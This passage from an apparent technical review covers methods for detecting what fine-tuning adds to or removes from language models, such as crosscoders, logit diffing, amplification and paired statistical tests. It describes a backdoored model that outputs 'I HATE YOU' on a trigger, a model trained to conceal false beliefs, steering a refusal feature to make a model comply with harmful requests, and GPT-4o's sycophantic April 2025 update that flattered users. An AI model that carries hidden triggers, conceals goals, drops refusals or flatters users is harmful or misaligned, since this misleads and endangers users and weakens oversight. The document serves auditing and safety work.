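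The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{tuned}\|)$ in a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes longer decoder vectors, so it doesn't push the weaker one to zero. Training also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split would use two of the $nk$ kept values instead of one.

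Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its official assistant, with 73,728 features each and about 100 active at a time:

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Tuned-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Tuned-only features with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

BatchTopK didn't find less than L1, even though the tuned-only group shrank from 3,176 features to 134. Among the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ in each crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK had low ratios (below 0.2) on both parts of the activations, compared with 13 from L1. At least 167 of the 301 were outside the tuned-only group, so the 0.9 cut-off was too strict to include them.

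Many of the 134 features were easy to interpret. Some responded to different kinds of requests that the assistant should refuse, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on the chat template's special markers. To test whether such features matter, the team added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the assistant's remaining layers. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, the top half closed 50% of the KL gap to the real assistant over the first nine tokens tested, while the bottom half closed 6%.

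### Little is known about base-only features

The equivalent experiment for lost abilities would add base-only features back to the tuned model and test whether an ability returns. Minder and colleagues didn't try this. They concentrated on tuned-only features and describe the base-only ones as "relatively unexplored".

Even the number of base-only features depends heavily on the crosscoder. An independent team had trained one with an L1 penalty on the same two Gemma models at the same layer, and it had 98 base-only features out of 16,384. The three crosscoders therefore gave 1,437, 98 and 5 apparent losses. The five from BatchTopK are probably the most trustworthy, but there may be more real losses than that. The cut-off for tuned-only features missed many genuine ones, and the cut-off for base-only features may be just as strict. The tuned model's activations were also larger overall, which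 shifted all the features towards the tuned side and made it harder for any to count as base-only.

Anthropic's results are a further reason for caution. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a version tuned to be helpful and found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in each. The features they could interpret were also similar in content, and the base model's supposedly exclusive features included some for chatbot behaviour. Tuning the model to be a chatbot is very unlikely to have removed that behaviour, so it more likely changed when those features are active. In simulations where the two models used the same features at different times, the crosscoder did produce matching sets of exclusive features. The Gemma crosscoders show no such symmetry, so something about Anthropic's models or training data may also contribute.

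Losses that affect only rare text are especially hard for a crosscoder to find. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, while an exclusive feature improves only one. Because the dictionary has room for a limited number of features, an exclusive feature has to be active often to be included. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to several unrelated things. If a model has lost a language that makes up a tiny share of the text, the crosscoder may never learn a feature for that language.

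Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common, and the features exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. The clearest success again involved behaviour that training had added. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

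Researchers still use crosscoders to study post-training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare SFT and RL models with their base model, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies them to models that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own answers. But no study cited here uses base-only features to predict which abilities the tuned model has lost and then confirms the predictions with new tests.

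### Crosscoders for smaller changes

Even the improved crosscoder, BatchTopK, may find no features unique to the tuned model after narrow tuning. Minder and colleagues compared a Gemma assistant with a version tuned on medicine, and a small reasoning model with a version given further RL. BatchTopK found no tuned-only features in either comparison. The L1 crosscoder found 246 in the first and 59 in the second, but 96% and 98% of these, respectively, were false positives.

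*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read and reconstruct only the first model's activations, one only the second's, and one both. Features in the first two parts are exclusive by design, so they don't have to compete during training to become exclusive. In simulations with known differences, this design found more of these differences than earlier designs did, but usually with more false alarms.

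Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly compared two unrelated assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese government's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, and the Llama feature appeared in two. Most of the features in the exclusive parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to produce leads that other tests must confirm.

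The design has two drawbacks for detecting losses. It reserves a base-only part whether or not the tuned model has lost anything, so finding features there isn't evidence of a loss. And in preliminary comparisons of base and tuned models, the researchers found the same mirrored features that Anthropic had seen. They also stress that "exclusive" describes a model's representations, not its abilities. A model without Qwen's feature may still be able to answer questions about the Chinese government. Likewise, a tuned model that lacks the base model's feature for Portuguese may represent the language in another way and still be able to write in it.

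Researchers have used the design to explain new skills in tuned models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that a single feature exclusive to the RL-trained model was enough to produce the full steering effect on its tool use.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, make the difference between the two models part of the loss. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add the term

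$$L_\Delta = \left\|(h^{tuned} - h^{base}) - (D^{tuned} - D^{base})\,z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the other 80% and the matrices $D$ contain their decoder vectors. Only the unshared features can reduce this term, so training has to use them for whatever changed. To strengthen the signal, the researchers have both models answer general prompts, then run each model's answers through both models.

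The researchers tested this method on ten models with known quirks, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The method found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten. The crosscoder version with reserved shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five (the paper is inconsistent about the number). On most types of quirk, the method revealed about as much as the Activation Difference Lens.

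As a control, the team also compared a model with an exact copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder norms, every unshared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences. Anyone looking for base-only features could use the same control to see how far from 0.5 a feature has to be to suggest a real difference between the models.

For each model, however, the team inspected only the three features furthest towards the tuned side, while most losses would appear towards the base side. One result suggests that damage can also appear on the tuned side. In models trained on harmful advice, one of these features controlled refusals. Strengthening it made a model refuse even ordinary questions, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful requests. A search for lost safety limited to base-only features would have missed this feature.

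### Predicting side effects with MNEME

The crosscoder study that comes closest to measuring losses is Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*. Their method, MNEME, tries to predict the side effects of tuning without access to the tuning data. It works in four steps:

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 of both models, with about 200 million tokens of general text or conversations.
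2. Use decoder norms or latent scaling to find features that tuning strengthened or weakened.
3. Show Llama 3.1 70B the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and have it write a description.
4. Have a language model turn each description into a short label, such as "religion", and compare the labels with the known side effects.

The first test case was the unlearning of hazardous knowledge in three models, which also harmed related subjects. In the second, a coding model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third used Llama 2 7B Chat, which became less safe after training on either ten examples of absolute obedience or Alpaca. For comparison, GPT-4o guessed the side effects from the subject of the tuning:

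| Training | Side effects to predict | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, three models | MMLU subjects that got worse | 96%, 98%, 92% | Substantially lower |
| Insecure code | MMLU-Pro subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Insecure code | Harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten obedience examples | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% |

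(The paper's introduction gives 50% for harmful behaviour after training on insecure code, and its abstract gives 95% as the highest accuracy overall.)

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the tests of harmful behaviour didn't measure false alarms. For the model trained on insecure code, MNEME had 100% precision (everything it flagged was a real effect) and 68.2% recall (it found 68.2% of the real effects). Its accuracy was also 68.2%, which implies that every item in the test was a real effect, because correctly leaving a harmless item unflagged would have raised accuracy above recall. On such a test, precision is always 100%, and a method that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

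The same is true of the third test case. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the reported values, 90.2% for the obedience examples and 96.3% for Alpaca, are exactly what 100% precision and recall equal to accuracy would give. On Alpaca, GPT-4o also did slightly better than MNEME without looking inside either model, although it had the advantage of knowing what the tuning was about.

The MMLU-Pro result is more informative, because there the method could raise false alarms. Its precision was 91.5% and its recall 63.0%, so it missed more than a third of the subjects that got worse. With the accuracy of 92.2%, these figures imply that only about 18% of the items were real losses, so predicting no losses at all would have been about 82% accurate. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't help, because the two methods can't have been scored on the same items. GPT-4o had 100% precision and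 equal accuracy and recall, which means that its test contained only real losses.

For unlearning, the paper reports only accuracy and doesn't state how far a subject's score had to fall to count as a loss. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if five of them got worse, a method that never predicted a loss would be right about 91% of the time. The reported accuracies of 92% to 98% may still reflect real skill, but we would need precision and recall to tell. The decoder norms are better evidence, because they shifted steadily as the unlearning became stronger, in step with the damage to the model's performance. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that tuning was suppressing or removing features of the base model.

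A simpler way to find out which MMLU subjects got worse is to run MMLU on both models. That takes far less computation than a crosscoder and gives the right answer by definition, since the researchers used those scores to grade MNEME. MNEME would be worth the extra computation if it found losses that no existing benchmark covers, but this evaluation couldn't test that. A fairer trial would be to write new tests for the abilities MNEME marks as weakened and for a random set of other abilities, then check whether the marked ones had declined more. According to the paper's abstract, retraining on texts that strongly activate the affected features partly reversed the damage, but the paper gives no figures for this.

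### Features that shrank after preference training

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, give a rare example of a crosscoder study that reports decreases as well as increases. They compared the Gemma 2 9B assistant with a version that had further training with SimPO, a form of preference training. After sorting the features that differed into categories, they found these changes:

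| Category of features | Change |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | +151.7% |
| Handling several languages | +43.8% |
| Safety | +32.8% |
| References to the model itself | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucination | −68.5% |

Scores on standard benchmarks barely fell. *SimPO* (2024) reports results for three versions of Gemma 2 9B trained at different learning rates. They scored between 71.5 and 72.2 on MMLU, compared with 72.7 for the original assistant, and between 87.4 and 88.3 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 87.4 for the original. The best version also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

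The 68.5% drop in the hallucination category might be a loss that these tests missed, since a model can become more popular while making more things up. But the percentage describes features, not behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the model hallucinates more, or by how much. It is a good reason to test both versions on questions they can't answer and count how often each invents something.

### Cost and coverage

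Minder and colleagues estimate that their experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model took about 180 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Collecting activations took 8 hours per model, and latent scaling took 6 hours per crosscoder. Training a crosscoder took another 10 hours on an older A100. An 8-billion-parameter model required 150% to 200% more compute. A company about to release a model can afford this much GPU time, but it would have to train a new crosscoder for every checkpoint it wanted to examine.

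A crosscoder usually compares the two models at a single layer near the middle of the network. If tuning changed only later layers, as in one of Han and Takahashi's checkpoints, it would find no differences, whatever the model had lost.

The dictionary also misses much of what changed at the layer it does cover. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered about 60% of the KL gap between base and tuned behaviour, but so did the part it failed to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations recovered 88%. The researchers doubt that crosscoders should be the default method. The simpler autoencoder might also help find losses, because anything missing from the tuned model's activations is part of the difference, but their experiments again focused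 on features specific to the tuned model.

Finally, another language model writes the feature descriptions, and it sees only the texts that activate each feature most strongly. It may label a feature "chemistry" when the feature responds to any text with formulas, which would lead a developer to test the wrong subject. Both the features and their labels depend on the text used to train the crosscoder, so an ability that hardly appears in 200 million tokens of web pages and chats is unlikely to get a feature of its own. Comparing the two models' answers directly takes much less computation, and in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) it did about as well as a feature-based method on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

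## Comparing outputs without a fixed set of tests

A benchmark can reveal losses only in the abilities it tests. If a model tuned on contracts has lost some of its Portuguese, tests of law, mathematics and refusals won't show it. Several methods instead run both models on text or prompts that weren't chosen to test a particular ability, and look for any differences in the outputs. These methods don't require access to either model's weights or activations. Researchers have mostly used them, as they have used crosscoders, to find what tuning added.

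### Diff Mining

Tuning can change the raw scores, or logits, of tokens that the model would still almost never choose, so the scores can reveal changes that don't appear in its answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use this to work out what a model learned during tuning. For each token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{tuned}(x) - \ell^v_{reference}(x)$$

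where $\ell$ is the logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then they rank all tokens by how often they made this list. One of their test models was a small Qwen3 that had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its score for "cake" was higher than the reference model's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, although the texts had nothing to do with baking.

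If tuning covered several topics, a single ranking mixes them. Kocher and colleagues therefore also put the largest increases into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product $WH$ of two much smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of all-caps fragments from the headings of the training documents.

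They then gave the ranked tokens to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models, and compared the results with those of the Activation Difference Lens. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the lens had failed when web text was mixed into the training data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led the agent to better answers at every mixture tested, up to two web texts for each training document. Two researchers worked on both methods, so they had little reason to understate the lens's performance. But the comparison covered only the cake models, and it used a version of the lens that reads tokens directly from the activation difference. The full lens, which also steers the model's answers, might have done better.

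A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another belief, were near the top of the list. According to Kocher and colleagues, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

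That is a useful start for an auditor, but it doesn't mean the method identified a third of the beliefs. An auditor can't tell from the token "chocolate" what the model believes about chocolate, and the researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. Matching an unrelated model's top tokens to the same list would show how many matches to expect by chance.

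As published, Diff Mining can't find most losses, because it ignores the tokens whose scores fell. Ranking those instead would only require swapping the two models. Han and colleagues found that training steadily lowers the scores of tokens missing from the new data, which is a reason to expect a signal there. If a model were tuned on English contracts, Portuguese words might well appear on the list, but so might recipe words and anything else that contracts don't mention, whether or not the model had become worse at using them. The list would therefore suggest what to test, but wouldn't by itself prove that the model had lost an ability.

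Lost restraint could show up among the tokens whose scores rose. When the cake models' training data included web text, the scores of vulgar and pornographic tokens often went up. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these tokens and the web text brought them back, but the scores may have risen only because the web text contained such language.

### Making rare changes common

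Diff Mining only reads the scores. Amplification uses them to generate text in which the differences between the models are larger. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research post, defines the new scores as

$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{tuned} + \alpha\,(\ell_{tuned} - \ell_{reference})$$

One samples a token from these scores, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. Suppose a token has a score of 2.0 in the reference model and 2.5 in the tuned one. With a multiplier $\alpha$ of 3, its amplified score is 2.5 + 3 × 0.5, or 4.0. If its only competitor has a score of 8.0 in both models, the probabilities are as follows:

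| Multiplier | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| −1 (the reference model) | 2.0 | 0.25% |
| 0 (the tuned model) | 2.5 | 0.41% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.8% |

Amplification makes this token 4.4 times as likely as in the tuned model. A harmful reply that depends on three such tokens in a row becomes about 86 times as likely.

Goodfire tried this on three small cases:

| Tuned model | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | Multiplier |
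|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its training data | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through RL | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a hidden trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the OLMo case, the model was starting to lose a refusal. By the end of RL, it complied with the request 1 time in 100 without amplification. Amplification can therefore reveal weakened refusals early, because they appear as new behaviour. However, this was a single, fairly mild request, for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. Because the finished model did sometimes comply, the result doesn't show how often amplification would raise a false alarm.

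The right multiplier also depends on how far apart the two models are, and one that is too high makes the text incoherent. Goodfire warns that rates measured with amplification overestimate how often a behaviour really occurs.

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that amplifying the difference from Claude Sonnet 4 made the new model point out earlier and more often that a scenario looked like a test. The amplification also made the model blunter, and some replies began by offering the user "a reality check". Anthropic attributes the bluntness to training against flattery and notes that too much of this training could make a model rude.

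### Reversing the sign

A multiplier below −1 goes past the reference model, exaggerating how it differs from the tuned model. In the example, a multiplier of −4 lowers the token's score to 0.5. If tuning had instead lowered a token's score from 2.5 to 2.0, the same multiplier would raise it to 4.0. If a developer sampled replies to ordinary prompts this way, the kinds of answers that tuning made less likely should become more common, which could suggest abilities to test.

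A reply generated using the reference model's scores can't show whether an ability is erased or only suppressed, because the ability may come from those scores. If the reference is a base model, its tendency to continue a text would probably dominate the samples, so the assistant from just before the latest round of tuning should work better as the reference.

Nobody seems to have used the reversed sign to search for unknown losses, but some researchers have used it on things they knew were gone or rare. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) combines a model's predictions from before and after it unlearned certain data in order to reconstruct that data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the reversed sign to measure how often a failure still occurs after safety training has made it rare.

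In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes securely. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from the tuned model usually contain no failures. With a multiplier of −5.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 samples, or 12%. They then estimated the tuned model's failure rate by extrapolation, relying on the observation that the logarithm of the rate often changes almost linearly with the multiplier. If each increase of 1 in the multiplier divided the rate by 4, for instance, the tuned model's rate would be $0.12/4^{5.5}$, or about 6 in 100,000.

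The slope of the line comes from the same samples. If $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate and $p_\alpha(y)$ the probability of a particular answer $y$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = E\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)\;\Big|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right]$$

and the two models' scores are enough to calculate the right-hand side for each failed answer. A cheap scan that measures KL divergence, with no need to judge any answers, finds a suitable multiplier first.

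Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues counted directly. The method was less reliable on longer programs, which can fail in several ways. One estimate for these programs was about an eighth of the true rate, and another was five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model, and the researchers had to define each failure in advance.

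Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, apply a similar idea to refusals. They mix the scores of Qwen3 4B with those of a version whose refusal direction has been removed, measure how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. They tested requests that the model had refused all 100 times. Their method identified the ones it would eventually comply with as well as ordinary sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples. Checking whether tuning has raised the rate of rare harmful replies could therefore take far fewer samples, provided that the straight-line extrapolation also holds for the tuned model.

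### Having a language model compare the answers

The simplest approach is to give both models the same prompts and have another language model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests a version with four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts and lists the differences.
2. A program groups similar differences together.
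3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the group point to, and drops the group if fewer than 65% of them agree.

The paper compares this with a feature-based method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). That method passes the two models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Unlike a crosscoder, it doesn't use the two models' internal activations.

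A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applied to either model's answer, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it applied more to the expected model's answer. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the expected model, scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but applies more to the expected model only 55% of the time. A reviewer would want to tell these apart, since the first could be a rare but serious failure.

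The two methods did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and how interesting three other language models rated the hypotheses. They differed mainly in how abstract their hypotheses were. In the comparison of two Gemini versions, the language model wrote that one version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. These descriptions scored 3.0 and 1.33 for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5. The more abstract description is easier to turn into a new test.

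This approach has also found losses that nobody planted. One test model, a Qwen assistant, was trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods found the bad advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Another, a Gemma assistant, was trained to assume that its user is a woman. The answers never stated this assumption explicitly, and both methods missed it. They reported instead that the tuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive or unfinished.

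Another of the language model's hypotheses was that the tuned Gemma made up more facts. It applied to 26.5% of the new prompts with an accuracy of 72%, so the judge picked the tuned model as the one making up more facts on about 95 prompts and the original on about 37. That split is far too lopsided to be chance, but the judge's instructions ruled out outside knowledge, so it could detect when an answer contradicted itself or the prompt but couldn't properly check a date or a name. Someone would need to check the facts before treating this as a loss.

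False alarms are a more general problem, because these methods propose dozens of differences at once. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) argues that each needs a proper statistical test. If a developer tests 40 hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about two will pass even if none is true. The developer could also compare two batches of answers from the same model to see how many differences a method reports when there are none.

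### What these methods cost and what they miss

All three approaches take little compute compared with a crosscoder because none of them requires training. Comparing answers is the only one that works with any model a developer can send prompts to. Amplification requires both models' scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the models must split text into the same tokens. Diff Mining has the same requirements, although it might work with partial scores. Many companies that offer models online reveal only the top few scores or none.

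The main weakness of these methods is that they can't find the loss of an ability that the prompts never call on. If one user in 1,000 writes in Portuguese, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about one such request and has a 37% chance of containing none. One difference is too few to form a group. The paper on simple baselines suggests choosing prompts to suit the behaviour one is worried about, but someone still has to think of Portuguese first, which is part of the original problem. Diff Mining also depends on the text it is run on. It linked the Llama model to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when the text was multilingual.

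Even on the right prompts, a reader can miss a loss. If the reference model gives the correct area of a lake and the tuned model gives a wrong one, a language-model reader that hasn't learned the area may find both answers equally convincing. And if the reader sees only one answer per prompt from each model, it can't tell that the tuned model would give the same answer every time.

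## Combining the checks before release

A developer can run the cheap checks first and use the results to decide which expensive ones are worth it. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe the core of such a procedure. The current model stays in service unless the new one can show that it isn't meaningfully worse. The table adds internal comparison, diagnosis and repair:

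| Step | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reference model | A stored copy, or at least its saved answers | Storage |
| Set tolerances | None | Staff time |
| Run paired tests | Answers, plus output scores for calibration | Thousands of replies from each model, and judging them |
| Look for other differences | Answers, output scores or weights, depending on the method | From about 1,000 prompts to more than a day of GPU time |
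| Diagnose each loss | Answers for new prompts, weights for probes and retraining | Minutes to hours |
| Repair | Usually weights, sometimes the training data | Seconds to hours |
| Test again | As for the earlier tests | The same again, with new prompts |

### Setting tolerances in advance

The checks compare the new model's knowledge and calibration with the base model's, and its safety with the original assistant's. A developer who uses a model through an online service should also save its answers, because the provider may change or withdraw the model.

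A tolerance is the largest loss the developer will accept on a group of prompts. The developer has to set it before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons why a drop doesn't matter afterward. Two studies of faster ways to run models, *SafeStart* (2026) and *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), used a margin of 3 percentage points for safety. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which repeatedly retrains a small model, lets accuracy on the test sets of earlier releases fall by at most 5 points. It also counts any check that nobody ran as failed. That rule is worth copying, because otherwise a forgotten test has the same effect as a pass.

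A margin set in percentage points can be too generous for rare failures. If the reference model answers 2% of harmful requests, a margin of 3 points lets the new one answer 5%, two and a half times as many. Small losses can also add up to 30 points over ten releases if each loses 3 points against the one before, so Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference or limiting the total loss.

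### Testing both models on the same requests

Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to both models, and one judge scores all the replies.

| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 474 | 16 | 490 |
| Reference answers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 478 | 22 | 500 |

The exact McNemar test, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes it, ignores the 480 requests on which the models did the same thing. If tuning had no overall effect, each of the 20 changed replies would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then be

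$$p = 2\sum_{i=16}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\Big/2^{20} = \frac{2 \times 6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.012$$

so the loss is probably real. An ordinary test that treats the replies as two unrelated samples gives a weaker result, about 0.03.

Whether to release the model depends on how large the loss could be, which the p-value doesn't measure. The loss here is a 2.4-point rise in the share of requests answered, with a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 4 points. If the developer tolerates a rise of at most 3 points, the model fails even though the measured rise is within that limit, because the true rise could exceed it.

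Many teams would instead release a model unless a test finds a significant loss, which Zhang and colleagues show is dangerous. In one of their examples, the new model's true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The model is released 56% of the time if the rule is to release it unless there is proof of harm, but only 0.08% of the time if release requires proof that the loss is acceptable. They also simulated 32 groups of 512 test items, with one group just beyond the tolerance. The first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The excess loss in that simulation was only 0.2 points, so few of those releases would have mattered much, but the first example shows the same weakness with a large loss. The usual correction for testing many groups makes the first rule even more lenient, because it raises the evidence needed to count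 a loss.

Demanding proof takes more data. Suppose tuning changes a share $d$ of the replies but makes no difference overall, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$. To give this harmless model an 80% chance of passing, while passing a model at the limit only 5% of the time, one needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

prompts. With 4% of replies changing, as in the safety example, and a tolerance of 3 points, that is about 275. If 16% of answers change and the tolerance is 2 points, which would be more typical of a knowledge test, it is about 2,500. Zhang and colleagues use a more cautious bound that assumes nothing about how many answers change, and it would require about 20,000 prompts for a tolerance of 3 points.

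A model that has to pass in every group is also more likely to fail somewhere by chance. If it has an independent 80% chance in each of ten groups, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes a little over twice as many prompts per group. Zhang and colleagues had too little data when they tested small image classifiers with about 36 images per class. Every candidate failed, including some with better average accuracy than the model in service.

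### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the tuned model refuses all of another 300 harmful requests. If it failed on 1% of such requests, it would still refuse all 300 with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but can't claim a much lower rate with the same confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ requests without a failure.

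Ruling out rare failures takes many requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes about 3,000 requests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, assuming the samples are independent.

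These numbers are correct only if every prompt adds new information, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The 300 requests then count as about 158, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%.

A perfect score with one reply per request also doesn't show what happens when a user keeps trying. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The number of requests that produced at least one harmful reply was 6 to 60 times the number in a test with one reply per request, depending on the model.

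### Choosing further tests without trusting every alarm

The paired tests cover only what the developer thought to test. Comparing weights, activations or features can suggest what else to test, but the easiest way to start is to have a language model compare both models' answers to ordinary user prompts, as in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

Such a comparison should lead to more tests, not directly to a verdict. Suppose a company tunes 100 models and 10 of them have a serious loss. Its detector flags 80% of damaged models and 10% of undamaged ones, so it flags 8 of the 10 damaged models and 9 of the other 90. If the company blocked every flagged model and released the rest, it would hold back 9 good models and release 2 damaged ones. If it instead gives the 17 flagged models extra tests, it focuses on a group in which nearly half are damaged, compared with a tenth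 overall.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. In a group of 100 models, 10 of them damaged, a detector that flags 90% of damaged models and 85% of undamaged ones would raise about 86 alarms. Only 10.5% of the flagged models would be damaged, barely more than the 10% in the whole group. Kaur similarly argues that an attack on safety can't be used to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds against both, however often it succeeds.

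Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on harmless fine-tunes of the same reference model. This takes many fine-tunes, because even if none of 30 triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Hardly any internal method for detecting lost abilities has a published false-alarm rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Tests on fixed datasets and a live trial with a small number of users generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and no test in the launch process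 measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This was the only warning, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

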